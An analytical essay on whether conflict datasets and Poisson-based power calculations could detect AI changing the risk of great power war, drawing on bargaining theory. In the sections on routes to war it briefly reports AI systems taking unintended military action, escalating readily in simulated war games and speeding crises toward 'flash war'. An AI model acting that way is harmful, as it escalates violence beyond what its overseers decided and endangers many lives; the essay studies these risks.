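# Can conflict statistics detect whether AI is changing the risk of great power war?

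## Great power war and what the datasets record

In a great power war, at least one great power fights on each side. The two World Wars are the best-known examples. They were also systemic wars, a narrower class that draws in most of the great powers of the day. Great power wars are rare. Political scientists and statisticians keep lists of past wars, with dates, participants and deaths, and use them to estimate how often wars begin and how large they grow.

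If the spread of AI is raising or lowering the risk of war between great powers, datasets that list wars should eventually record more or fewer of them. How long an analyst would have to wait to detect the change depends on which states count as great powers, what the compilers of each dataset chose to include, and how much anyone can learn about a rate from a handful of events.

### Who is a great power?

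*Great Power Wars, 1495-1815* (Levy 1994) defines a great power as a state that plays a major role in international security, has high military capability relative to other states, can project force beyond its borders, and is regarded by other states as a great power. In Levy's data, a great power war has a great power on each side and averages at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, a threshold that excludes long conflicts with little fighting. Levy also recorded each war's "extent", the number of great powers that fought in it, which is highest for systemic wars.

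They are a small group. A longer list of Levy's, covering 1495 to 1975, has 113 wars that involved a great power and only nine that involved almost all of them, according to The Strategist's *Is major war obsolete?* That is a little under two per century. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, whose project the Mershon Center's *An End to War* describes, arrived at two per century over the past five hundred years, or about a 2 percent chance in any one year. (The agreement is less impressive than it looks, since both counts cover nearly the same centuries and therefore nearly the same wars.)

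Levy's definition doesn't specify how much power counts as a "high level of military capability". Lind (2024) tried to set thresholds by taking the states that scholars agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990, checking which measures of national power set them apart, and finding the level a state had to reach to join them. The thresholds are lower than many people assume. Great powers often had only a quarter or a third of the leading state's economic output, and the Soviet Union at its peak had about 44 percent of America's. Even so, only the United States and China meet the thresholds today. Germany and Japan have large enough economies but not strong enough armed forces, while Russia and India are near the economic thresholds but far below the one for military spending.

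The Correlates of War Project, the academic group behind the most widely used war data, includes Russia on its own list of "major powers" (*State System Membership List Codebook*, 2024). How many states count as great powers matters a great deal. Five great powers form ten pairs that could go to war with each other, while two form only one. If there are only two, any war between them involves every great power, so the distinction between a great power war and a systemic war disappears. A base rate from centuries with more great powers does not carry over cleanly to a world with two.

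### Three hard cases

The Korean War of 1950–53 began when North Korea, with Soviet and Chinese support, invaded the South. It became a war between an American-led United Nations force and a very large Chinese army. Whether it was a great power war depends on whether China was a great power in 1950. It seems right to count it, because China's army fought the United States to a stalemate outside its own borders, which shows that China could project force. The case against is that China was poor, its government was a year old, and other states were split about its standing. The Soviet Union and Britain recognized the new government promptly, but, as the Correlates of War Project notes, it had no seat in the United Nations until 1971. If Korea counts, the last great power war ended in 1953, 73 years ago; otherwise it ended in 1945, 81 years ago.

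Russia's war in Ukraine raises a different problem. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research group that publishes yearly counts, registered at least 94,700 deaths in it during 2025 alone, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). Russia fights on one side and the United States and its allies have armed the other. Does that put great powers on both sides? Under the usual coding rule it does not. Sarkees (2023), in *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)*, the codebook for the Correlates of War list, sets the minimum for taking part: a state must commit 1,000 troops or suffer 100 battle-related deaths. Weapons, money and intelligence do not count, in any quantity. (North Korea, which sent thousands of soldiers to fight for Russia in 2024, would pass.)

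Russia is not a great power by Lind's thresholds, so the war would not count as a great power war even if American divisions joined it. Few people would accept that, because a direct war between the two largest nuclear powers is among the main things people fear when they talk about great power war. This is a good reason to count Russia as a great power when studying catastrophic risk, whatever its military budget.

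The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, is easier to classify. heltaher's personal data site, *The Peace That Never Came*, gives 3,334 deaths for the first 31 days. This is weak evidence and doesn't separate soldiers from civilians, but the war probably passes the usual threshold for an interstate war. Only one side includes a great power, so it would not be a great power war unless Chinese or Russian troops entered the fighting.

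So the definition admits at most one of the three. It also leaves out much that matters, such as a war in which one great power arms another's enemy for years and enormous numbers of people die.

### What the war lists contain

*After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, describes the Correlates of War (COW) list of interstate wars as the primary database in the debate over whether war is declining. A war enters the list if organized armed forces of states engage in sustained combat and at least 1,000 combatants die within twelve months. Both sides must also be capable of "effective resistance", which excludes massacres. The list officially runs from 1816 to 2007, but its first war dates from 1823 and its last from 2003. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) counts 95 wars in that span, an average of one every 1.91 years. The smallest killed 1,000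 soldiers, the minimum by definition, and the largest, the Second World War, killed 16,634,907.

COW defines "state" strictly. Before 1920, a country needed more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France to count as one. Much of the world did not qualify. Spagat and colleagues point out that COW has no interstate wars at all in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and that China appears to be at peace until 1884, well after the Opium Wars. The compilers also end one war and start another in the data when one of the parties doing most of the fighting changes, so a civil war can become an interstate war partway through.

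Project Mars, which the political scientist Jason Lyall published in 2020, drops the requirement that the parties be states. It lists 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, each involving direct battle between military organizations and at least 500 battlefield deaths in total. Most of the wars it adds took place in the nineteenth century, so the choice of list affects whether war appears to have declined. The two lists should differ less on great power wars, since Britain and France recognized nearly all the great powers.

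Both lists count soldiers killed but not civilians, and even soldiers' deaths are hard to count. Spagat and colleagues cite evidence that COW overstates battle deaths in the Iran–Iraq war of 1980–88 by a factor of two or more. They also discuss political scientist Tanisha Fazal's argument that, because military medicine has improved, many soldiers who would once have died are now injured instead. A war that would have passed the 1,000-death threshold in 1870 might fall short of it today and go unrecorded.

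UCDP's series starts in 1946 and comes out every year. It includes any conflict that involves a state and in which fighting kills at least 25 people in a year. UCDP calls the conflict a "war" if the deaths reach 1,000 in a calendar year. UCDP's death counts include civilians killed in the fighting (Our World in Data, *Deaths in state-based conflicts by region*, 2026), so they are not comparable with COW's.

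| Dataset | Who can be a party | Deaths required | Years covered | Wars | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COW interstate wars | Recognized states | 1,000 combatants within twelve months | 1816–2007 | 95 | Version 4.0, 2011 |
| Project Mars | States and other organized forces | 500 on the battlefield over the whole war | 1800–2011 | 252 | 2020 |
| UCDP conflicts involving a state | A state on at least one side | 25 a year for a conflict, 1,000 for a war | 1946–2025 | 13 active in 2025 | June 2026 |

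UCDP recorded 65 conflicts involving a state in 2025, the most since the series began. Of these, 13 were wars, the most since 1992, and eight were between states, up from two in 2023. Uppsala University puts deaths from all organized violence at about 244,600. About 153,000 of these were battle deaths in conflicts involving states, and the war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for some 62 percent of those. Most of the remaining deaths, around 76,500, were from one-sided violence, above all in Sudan. But *Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026), a summary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), describes the whole total as "battle-related deaths".

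The year 2025 was a record one for conflict between states, but it added no great power wars to the count. The conflicts included Russia against Ukraine, India against Pakistan and Iran against Israel, and PRIO also names Thailand against Cambodia and Afghanistan against Pakistan. None of these had a great power on each side.

### Where the record stops

The war lists behind the published tests end too early to provide evidence about AI. The Correlates of War (COW) war data stop in 2007. The interstate list went online in March 2011, according to the project's *COW War Data, 1816* page, and its *Data Sets* page still offers the same version. In July 2026 the project named Paul Poast of the University of Chicago as the new host of the war data, so an update may come. Project Mars stops in 2011. The Expanded War Dataset, a less Eurocentric revision of COW used in Gleditsch and Pickering's *Wars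 are becoming less frequent* (2014), stops in 2010. The corrected list in Reiter, Stam and Horowitz's *A deeper look at interstate war data* (2016) reaches 2013. Even COW's list of militarized interstate disputes, which includes threats and minor uses of force, ends in 2014.

COW, Project Mars and the Expanded War Dataset end before 2012, when an image-recognition result set off the current wave of neural networks. The other two lists end only a year or two after it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and no war on any of these lists began in the era of large language models. The lists provide a baseline for how often wars of various kinds started before AI could have had much influence on them.

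COW has a long baseline, but it stops before the AI years. Extending it to cover 2008 to 2026 would add about ten interstate wars at the earlier rate, but no great power wars, because none has happened. UCDP covers the AI years and also publishes provisional lists of violent events during the year. The July 2026 edition runs to June, according to an update log from Our World in Data. But UCDP's series provides almost no baseline for great power war, because it starts in 1946 and contains no systemic war and either one great power war or none, depending on whether the Korean War counts.

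### Rates, chance and statistical power

If someone had a complete and current list of wars, they would start testing whether the risk had changed by calculating the annual rate, which is the average number of wars of a given kind that begin per year. Braumoeller's two systemic wars per century give a rate of 0.02.

The usual model of how wars arrive is the Poisson process, in which wars occur at random, independently of one another, and at a constant average rate. Under this model, the chance of a new war does not depend on how long ago the last one happened. The expected number of wars, m, is the rate multiplied by the number of years, and the probability of exactly k wars is e^(−m) × m^k / k!.

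At a rate of 0.02 systemic wars per year, the expected number over 50 years is one. If AI doubled the rate to 0.04 on the first day and held it there, the expected number would be two.

| Systemic wars in 50 years | Probability at the old rate (2% a year) | Probability at the doubled rate (4% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| One | 36.8% | 27.1% |
| Two | 18.4% | 27.1% |
| Three | 6.1% | 18.0% |
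| Four or more | 1.9% | 14.3% |

The analyst does not know which column describes the real world. The standard procedure is to assume that nothing has changed (the null hypothesis) and calculate the probability that chance alone would produce at least as many wars as were observed. By convention, the result is statistically significant if that probability is below 5 percent. At the old rate, the probability of three or more wars is 8 percent, so it would take at least four wars to reach significance.

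Statistical power is the probability that the test detects a change of a given size when the change is real. Here it is the probability of seeing four or more wars at the doubled rate, which is 14.3 percent. If AI doubled the risk of systemic war for half a century, the test would miss the change about six times out of seven. A positive result would come only after at least four such wars, too late to be useful as a warning.

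A fall in the risk is even harder to detect. If AI abolished systemic war, 50 years without one would be weak evidence of the change, because at the old rate of two per century, the chance of a 50-year period without one is 37 percent. That chance drops below 5 percent only at about 150 years (e^(−3) is 4.98 percent). The Mershon Center gives the same figure for Braumoeller's project, stating that at that rate the world would need 150 years without a systemic war to establish a trend toward peace.

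A negative result, then, is not evidence that the risk is unchanged unless the test had a good chance of finding a change.

All of this relies on the Poisson model, which is a simplification but fits the worldwide timing of interstate wars tolerably well. Clauset compared the gaps between the 95 COW wars with the gaps the model predicts and got a p-value of 0.13, meaning that data from a true Poisson process would fit at least as badly about 13 percent of the time. This result is not a reason to reject the model, but it is only weak support for it.

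Conflicts between the same two states tend to cluster in time. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, measured 2,369 gaps between the end of one conflict and the start of the next within the same pair. Between about 250 and 20,000 days, the gaps followed a power law, whereas a Poisson process would give an exponential curve. This means a pair that has just fought is more likely to fight again soon than a pair that has been at peace for decades. Most of these conflicts were disputes short of war, so the finding may not fully apply to wars. Clustering within pairs can disappear when conflicts are added up across the whole world, but this is much less likely when only a few great powers could fight each other. The assumption that wars occur independently is therefore less reliable for great powers, and clustering would usually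 make a real change in risk harder to distinguish from chance.

### Has the risk changed, can the data show it, and did AI cause it?

The risk of systemic war can change without the data showing it. Suppose again that the rate of such wars doubled in the 2020s. The risk would have risen immediately, even if no war ever followed. Detecting the change depends on statistical power, and given the figures above, the data probably cannot show it within the lifetime of most people now working on the problem.

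A count of wars cannot by itself show whether AI caused a change in their frequency. Lind dates China's rise to great power status to the past two decades, nearly the same period in which modern AI appeared. Many scholars of international relations expect a shift in the balance of power to raise the risk of war even without new technology. An analyst who finds a significant increase in wars by 2050 will therefore still have to rule out China's rise as the cause. Finding no significant increase would reveal very little about whether AI made war more likely.

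## How AI could raise or lower the risk, and what each route would leave in the data

AI could change the risk of great power war in several ways at once, and each would leave a different trace in the data. One might lead to more disputes without more wars, while another might lead to fewer disputes but larger wars when those disputes escalate. To work out which traces to expect, an analyst first needs a theory of why wars happen.

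### War as a failed bargain

War destroys lives and wealth that both sides could have kept, so there should usually be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops states from reaching one.

In his example, two states divide $100. Either can choose war instead, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so both do better under any split that gives each more than $30. In general, suppose state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B as fractions of the stake. Both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this bargaining range is the combined cost of the war, so a costlier war leaves more room for a deal.

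Rational leaders can still fail to reach the deal because they know things about their own forces and resolve that a rival does not, and they have reasons to bluff. If both states in the example feel certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and a plan of attack, but revealing that plan in order to win concessions might have ruined it.

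Leaders can also face a commitment problem. A state that is gaining power cannot credibly promise not to use it, so a declining rival may attack now to avoid having to accept worse terms later. Suppose a stake yields 1 unit a year and both sides value each year 10 percent less than the one before, which makes the stake worth 10 units in all. The rising state's chance of winning a war will jump from 50 to 70 percent next year. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 5 units less the cost of the war. If it waits, the rising state can give it everything this year, but from next year on will offer only what a weaker opponent would accept. In Fearon's model, attacking now is the better choice as long as war costs the declining state less than 4 units, or 40 percent of the stake's total value.

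A large advantage from striking first can also make every deal unstable. This happens when attacking first, rather than being attacked first, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the combined cost of the war as a share of what is at stake. In the $100 example, the increase would have to be over 40 percentage points.

Finally, states might fight because they cannot divide what is at stake. Fearon finds this the least convincing explanation for war, because states can add side payments or link one issue to another. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies his mechanisms to very rapid AI progress, agrees but offers a possible case in which one government is determined to build powerful AI and another is determined to stop anyone from building it. But the two could still bargain over limits, delays and inspections, so this route probably adds little to the risk.

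Fearon assumes in his model that leaders are rational and suffer the consequences of their decisions, but he accepts that real leaders misjudge things and that some benefit from wars that harm other people. AI could affect both how well leaders judge and how much they suffer from the wars they choose.

### Six routes to war, and why they may be unlikely

Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, of the American research organization RAND, examined six ways AI might contribute to a war in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025):

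- AI gives a state a military or economic advantage that tempts it into aggression.
- A state attacks to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage.
- AI lowers the human and material cost of war.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders look abroad for a distraction.
- An AI system takes military action that nobody intended.
- AI tools give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

The four researchers conclude that these scenarios are unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises and nuclear weapons discourage aggression. They add that institutions, human oversight and crisis-management procedures limit the remaining danger.

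These are good reasons to expect peace in any given year, but nearly all of them applied before AI. They explain why the base rate is low but don't show whether it is changing. If AI doubled the annual risk of systemic war from 2 to 4 percent, RAND's conclusion would still hold, because the chance of avoiding such a war each year would be 96 percent. Two of the routes, accidents and bad advice, would also weaken the oversight and crisis management that the argument relies on.

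### Striking before a rival pulls ahead

The preventive route fits Fearon's commitment problem most closely. He cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgment that every great power war from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The AI version concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. A government might attack a rival's data centers, chip factories or researchers if it believed the rival was about to build AGI and become dominant.

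Analysts disagree about how likely this is. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also starts from Fearon and concludes that the risk of such a war is significant. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think the probability is low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one. This is plausible, because a state that already had AGI might expect to win with few losses, while one without it would be risking a war on a forecast about someone else's research.

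Fearon himself doubts the premise in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that economic and conventional military superiority give a state little ability to conquer a nuclear-armed opponent. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. In terms of his 1995 model, AI may barely change p (the probability that one side wins a war) between nuclear powers, which would give the declining state much less reason to attack.

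Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. The disagreement seems to depend mainly on this point. Fearon's argument shows that a well-informed government should not panic, but it is weaker evidence about what a frightened one would do. Mueller also notes that China may prefer to let America reach AGI first and copy the results, in which case an attack would be self-defeating.

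If the preventive route led to war, the data might show little sign of it beforehand. The number of disputes might not rise, and lists of disputes might never include unattributed sabotage or cyberattacks. The war could be large, because the targets would be inside a major power's own territory.

### Threats to nuclear retaliation

AI would do more to upset the balance if it let one state destroy another's nuclear forces in a single strike, or shield itself from retaliation. Fearon thinks neither is likely. The attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, without a realistic rehearsal. The defender could respond with decoys, random movements and command systems cut off from outside networks. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile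 defense.

He is less reassuring about the period when states are rebuilding their deterrents. Arms races could follow, and in a severe crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) also treats secure retaliation as central to whether AI makes nuclear powers less stable.

AI could raise the risk of war while making lower-level disputes less common. The stability–instability paradox holds that nuclear weapons deter all-out war but leave states free to fight at lower levels. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* criticizes this reading, so it is far from settled. But if it is right, and AI made nuclear retaliation less secure, governments would be more careful about small clashes because any of them might escalate. Disputes would become rarer but more dangerous,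 and an analyst who used their frequency as a warning sign would wrongly conclude that the risk of war was falling.

AI might also strengthen deterrence. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Fewer states would then challenge such threats, but if a threat failed, the war that followed could be enormous.

### Better information, for one side or both

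The argument that AI lowers the risk is mostly about information. Political scientist Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that most crises escalate because adversaries misread each other's signals and limits. Advanced AI could simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or trace the economic damage from sanctions, before anyone acted. She thinks the long, murky period before AGI is the dangerous part, so fast progress would be safer than slow progress if rivals could observe it, for example through published evaluations and the amount of computing power in use. In 2025 she assumed this period would last another 15 to 30 years. AI has since advanced faster than that suggests, which by her argument lowers the risk only if rivals can see the progress. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks the speed itself is the danger, because competitors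 cut corners on safety and security.

Monitoring could help with commitment problems too. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests AI arms inspectors that confirm one agreed fact about a weapons program and reveal nothing else, and AI arbiters with the authority to enforce a treaty. If these worked, a rising power could make credible promises. But the essay predicts that the added dangers will arrive before anyone trusts such tools enough to use them.

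The optimistic case has some problems. Fearon points out that nobody has test data for questions like whether a war between the United States and China would turn nuclear, so it would be very hard to tell an excellent forecast from a misleading one. His older work raises the deeper problem that states hide information because they benefit from hiding it, and a better forecasting tool does not remove that incentive. In 1904, Japan's superior intelligence widened its disagreement with Russia about who would win, because Russia didn't have the same information. AI that improves only one side's estimates could do the same.

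Military planners also have reasons to keep rivals confused. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends that the American military look for ways to use AI in deception. Deception may help win a war, but it makes it harder for two governments to agree beforehand on who would win.

If both sides get better information, the number of disputes might stay about the same while a smaller share of them become wars. The average war could still get larger. Better information would prevent wars that begin from a misjudgment, and those wars can end once the fighting has corrected it. A larger share of the remaining wars would come from commitment problems, which a few battles do less to resolve.

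### Less time to decide, and too much trust in the machine

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that existing AI could speed up escalation and overload leaders with information during a crisis. In the extreme case, a "flash war", automated systems on both sides would respond to each other faster than people could intervene. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* says that several authors warn of this, but that the literature pays too little attention to how AI might help states bargain. A 2026 incident involving a Chinese vessel, which Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, has made the worry more concrete.

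Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. If that is right, faster machines matter less than they seem to, because leaders would still have to choose war after the first exchange. But much of this history comes from crises in which leaders had days or weeks to back down, so it is weaker evidence about a crisis that lasts an hour. Shorter decision times should raise the share of disputes that escalate without changing the number of disputes. They should also shorten the time between the first incident and the first battle, which a simple count of wars would not show.

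People can also defer to a machine even when they have plenty of time. ANU's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) warns that automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without question, could affect decisions to go to war. Horowitz expects this bias to become less likely as people gain experience with AI, which would make the danger temporary. Language models have also escalated readily in some simulated war games, though real advisers work under different constraints.

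AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more optimistic about the machines themselves. One reason it gives is that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement rules out a launch decided by AI, but a president can comply with it fully and still start a war by believing a mistaken warning from an AI system.

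Governments have long made the same mistake by being overconfident in their own technology. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* observes that aggressors often begin with a theory of quick victory, often based partly on a new technology. Germany trusted its railways and industry in 1914, and the United States trusted precision weapons in Iraq in 2003. These cases are hand-picked, and a fair test would also count the governments that acquired a new weapon and stayed at peace. Still, they are a reason to look for wars that last longer and kill more people than the side that started them expected.

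### Cheaper and less bloody force

Drones and other autonomous weapons could let a state fight while losing fewer of its own soldiers. In Fearon's example, halving the cost of war from $20 to $10 a side shrinks the range of deals both sides prefer to war from $40 to $20. A first-strike advantage of 20 percentage points, rather than 40, is then enough to make every deal unstable. Acceptable deals still exist without such an advantage, but each side has less room to misjudge the other.

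On the other hand, Fearon guesses that AI will favor defenders on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* also forecasts that AI prediction will favor defense over the next 5 to 15 years. A defensive advantage would widen the bargaining range again. Fearon adds that if hackers can get into almost any military system, no commander can be sure a complicated attack will work, which is a mild reason not to launch one.

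If AI lets states fight with fewer deaths, fighting could increase while the number of recorded wars falls. Two great powers could spend a year destroying each other's drones, ships and satellites without reaching the 1,000 deaths needed to count as a war in the Correlates of War data.

### The predicted traces

The table below applies the bargaining model to each route. Its entries are inferences, and several could be wrong. The "Disputes" column covers threats, displays and uses of force between great powers, and the next column gives the share of those disputes that become wars.

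| Route | Disputes | Share that escalate | Number of wars | Size of wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive attack on a rising rival | Little change | Up | Up | Up |
| Less secure nuclear retaliation | Down | Up | Unclear | Up |
| Better information on both sides | Little change | Down | Down | Perhaps up on average |
| Better information on one side | Little change | Up | Up | Unclear |
| Trusted monitoring of agreements | Down | Down | Down | Little change |
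| Shorter decision times | Little change | Up | Up | Unclear |
| Misplaced trust in AI advice or weapons | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| Cheaper, less bloody force | Up | Unclear | Up, though recorded wars may fall | Down |
| Domestic upheaval | Up | Down | Little change | Little change |

The last row depends on the assumption that a leader who wants a foreign distraction will pick a dispute that looks safe, and a war with another great power does not look safe.

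Preventive attacks, one-sided information and shorter decision times would be hard to tell apart in the data, because all three raise the share of disputes that escalate. Only the size of the resulting wars might separate them, and one or two wars would be too few for that.

### How opposite effects cancel

More than one of these routes will probably operate at once. Suppose great powers have 40 disputes a decade and 5 percent become wars, which makes two wars. Cheap drones then double the disputes to 80, while better information on both sides halves the share that become wars, to 2.5 percent. The expected number of wars is still two, so the war count would not reveal either effect of AI. The rise in disputes would be detectable, because under a Poisson model 80 is more than six standard deviations above an expected 40.

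Death tolls can hide a change in the same way. If wars became half as frequent and twice as deadly, the expected death toll would stay the same.

Effects can also cancel over time. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* predicts that the dangers will come first and the remedies later. Suppose the annual rate of systemic war doubles from 2 to 4 percent for 20 years, then falls to two-thirds of 1 percent for the next 30. The expected number of wars over the 50 years is 0.8 plus 0.2, or one, the same as at the old rate. But the chance of at least one systemic war in the first 20 years rises from 33 to 55 percent. Under the Poisson model, each possible 50-year total is as likely with the changing rate as with the old one, so no test based on that total could tell them apart.

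## How long it would take to detect a change in the frequency of great power war

If AI ended systemic war for good, it would take about 150 years of peace to establish the change, assuming Braumoeller's baseline of 2 percent a year. The 150-year figure is the Mershon Center's, and it follows from a Poisson model in which the chance of no war in T years is e^(−0.02T). That chance falls to 0.05 when T = ln(20) ÷ 0.02. Since ln(20) is about 3, the wait at any other baseline is about 3 divided by the annual rate.

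Clauset traces the model to Lewis Fry Richardson, who applied it to wars in 1944, and calls it "stationary", meaning that the rules that generate wars do not change over time. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, Braumoeller defended treating the decisions of governments as chance by comparing war to a Coke machine that sometimes fails to deliver. Everything inside the machine is mechanical, but a customer who can't see the mechanism can only talk about the odds of getting a Coke.

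Counting from 1945, the 150 years end in 2095. Clauset, using a different model, also thinks the long peace would have to last about another century. To detect an effect of AI, the count has to start later, because peace before AI could have affected governments is not evidence about its effects. If the count starts with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the earliest possible date for detection is 2172. If one systemic war happened in that time, detection would take 237 years in all.

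The 150-year wait assumes the most favorable case for detection, in which AI abolished systemic war. If AI only halved the rate, the chance of going 150 years without such a war would be 22 percent, so an analyst who waited that long would probably still fail to detect the change.

### Which wars set the baseline

Braumoeller gave Popular Science a rougher baseline of "about one or two big wars per century". At one per century, detecting a change would take 300 years, so the choice of baseline matters as much as anything else in the calculation.

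The figure of two per century matches Levy's list of ten "general wars" since 1495, which Goldstein prints beside other scholars' lists in *War/Hegemony Debate 2*. The political scientist George Modelski lists five, partly because he treats the two World Wars as one long war. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein lists three: the Thirty Years' War, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the World Wars, which he also counts as one. These scholars mostly agree about what happened but disagree about what makes a war big enough to reorder the international system.

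A longer list gives a much higher rate. Levy's *War in the Modern Great Power System* records the wars that great powers fought from 1495 to 1975. Goldstein's *Data Analysis 3* reprints the list, which has 119 wars (a few more than The Strategist counted). Great powers fought on both sides in 64 of them.

| Baseline | Wars | Wars per century | Years without war needed to show a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
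| Wallerstein's world wars, since 1495 | 3 | 0.6 | 480 |
| Modelski's global wars, since 1494 | 5 | 1.0 | 290 |
| Levy's general wars, since 1495 | 10 | 2.1 | 144 |
| Levy's great power wars, 1816–1975 | 9 | 5.6 | 53 |
| Levy's great power wars, 1495–1975 | 64 | 13.3 | 23 |

The bottom row gives a short detection time, but it is the least trustworthy row because it assumes that wars began at a constant rate. Of the 64 great power wars, 26 began in the sixteenth century, 17 in the seventeenth, 10 in the eighteenth, 6 in the nineteenth and 5 in the twentieth, a fall of four-fifths. The share of time that great powers spent at war also fell. *The Past and Future of War* puts it at 95 percent in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, 71 percent in the eighteenth and 29 percent from 1815 to 1914.

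An average over five centuries can therefore make an ordinary modern peace look very unlikely. In 1991 Levy reported a calculation that the chance of 44 years without a great power war was about 0.005, given the experience of the past five centuries. Siverson and Ward (2002) quote this figure in *The Long Peace* to dispute it. It implies a rate of about 12 percent a year, which is close to the average for the whole list but more than twice the rate since 1815. Siverson and Ward count ten great power wars between 1816 and 2000, or roughly one every two decades. The two lists differ on a few cases, but both make 5 percent a year a reasonable modern baseline for great power wars of any size. At that rate, it would take 60 years of peace to establish that the frequency had declined.

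Siverson and Ward also allow for the changing number of great powers by counting pairs. By their tables, seven pairs went to war between 1816 and 1913, out of 1,476 pair-years (one pair-year is one pair of great powers coexisting for one year). Between 1947 and 2000, three pairs went to war, all in Korea, out of about 630 pair-years. Both rates are a little under 0.5 percent per pair per year. If the United States and China are now the only great powers, as Lind's thresholds imply, only one pair remains, and it would take over 600 years of peace to show that its rate of war had fallen. Adding Russia makes three pairs and shortens the wait to about 210 years. The estimated rates are too low, since they leave out both World Wars, and the two leading rivals are presumably more likely to fight than an average pair.

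The estimated rate of war is also subject to sampling error. Ten wars in 481 years are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from 1.0 to 3.8 per century. Detecting a change would take 300 years of peace at the lowest of these rates and 78 at the highest. One way to allow for this uncertainty is to calculate the chance that all ten wars would fall in the first 481 years of a longer span if the rate never changed. That chance drops to 5 percent when the span reaches 649 years, so the peace would have to last 168 years rather than 144. This correction always lengthens the wait, though only modestly here.

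### Planning a test for a rise

An analyst testing whether AI has raised the rate of great power war needs to choose how large an increase to look for and how reliable the test should be. A common standard is a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase of the chosen size (the test's statistical power). The test is one-sided, meaning it looks only for an increase.

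The analyst finds how many wars would be statistically significant if the old rate still held, then calculates the power, which is the probability of getting a significant result at the new rate. The analyst repeats this for longer periods until the power reaches 80 percent.

Take a fivefold rise, from 2 to 10 percent a year, over 55 years. The old rate gives an expected 1.1 wars. The chance of three or more is about 10 percent, which is too high, and the chance of four or more is 2.6 percent, so the threshold is four. The new rate gives an expected 5.5 wars, and the chance of at least four is 80 percent. So 55 years are just enough. (At 41 years a threshold of three wars would do, but the power would be 77 percent. Anyone willing to accept that could save 14 years.)

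The same steps give the other rows of this table. For a fall in the rate, the analyst looks for surprisingly few wars instead.

| Change in the annual rate | Years needed at a 2% baseline | Years needed at a 5% baseline | Wars that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 450 | 180 | At least 15 |
| Tripling | 150 | 60 | At least 7 |
| Fivefold rise | 55 | 22 | At least 4 |
| Tenfold rise | 15 | 6 | At least 2 |
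| Fall to half | 970 | 390 | At most 12 |
| Fall to a fifth | 315 | 125 | At most 2 |
| Fall to zero | 150 | 60 | None |

The waits in the second and third columns differ by a factor of 2.5 because the test depends only on the expected number of wars, which is the rate times the number of years. The test's power does not rise smoothly over time because wars come in whole numbers. For a tenfold rise from the 2 percent baseline, power reaches 80 percent after 15 years, falls below that level between about years 18 and 21 because the threshold rises to three wars, and then recovers.

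Small changes take much longer to detect than large ones. A doubling takes eight times as long to detect as a fivefold rise. A halving takes twice as long as a doubling because there are fewer wars to count.

Over 30 years, the smallest increase in risk that the test would detect with 80 percent power is about sevenfold, to 14 percent a year. Over 50 years, it is about five and a half times. If AI doubled or tripled the risk of systemic war for a few decades, the increase would most likely go undetected in war counts.

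### Why the real waits are longer

All these figures assume that the rate changes once and then stays constant. Detecting a doubling from the 2 percent baseline would require the new rate to hold until about 2480. An analyst who started a similar count 450 years ago would have begun with France, England, Spain, the Austrian Habsburgs and the Ottoman Empire. Of these, only France and Britain were still on Levy's list of great powers by 1975. The rest of world politics could not be held constant for that long, so the test is impractical for detecting a doubling at this baseline.

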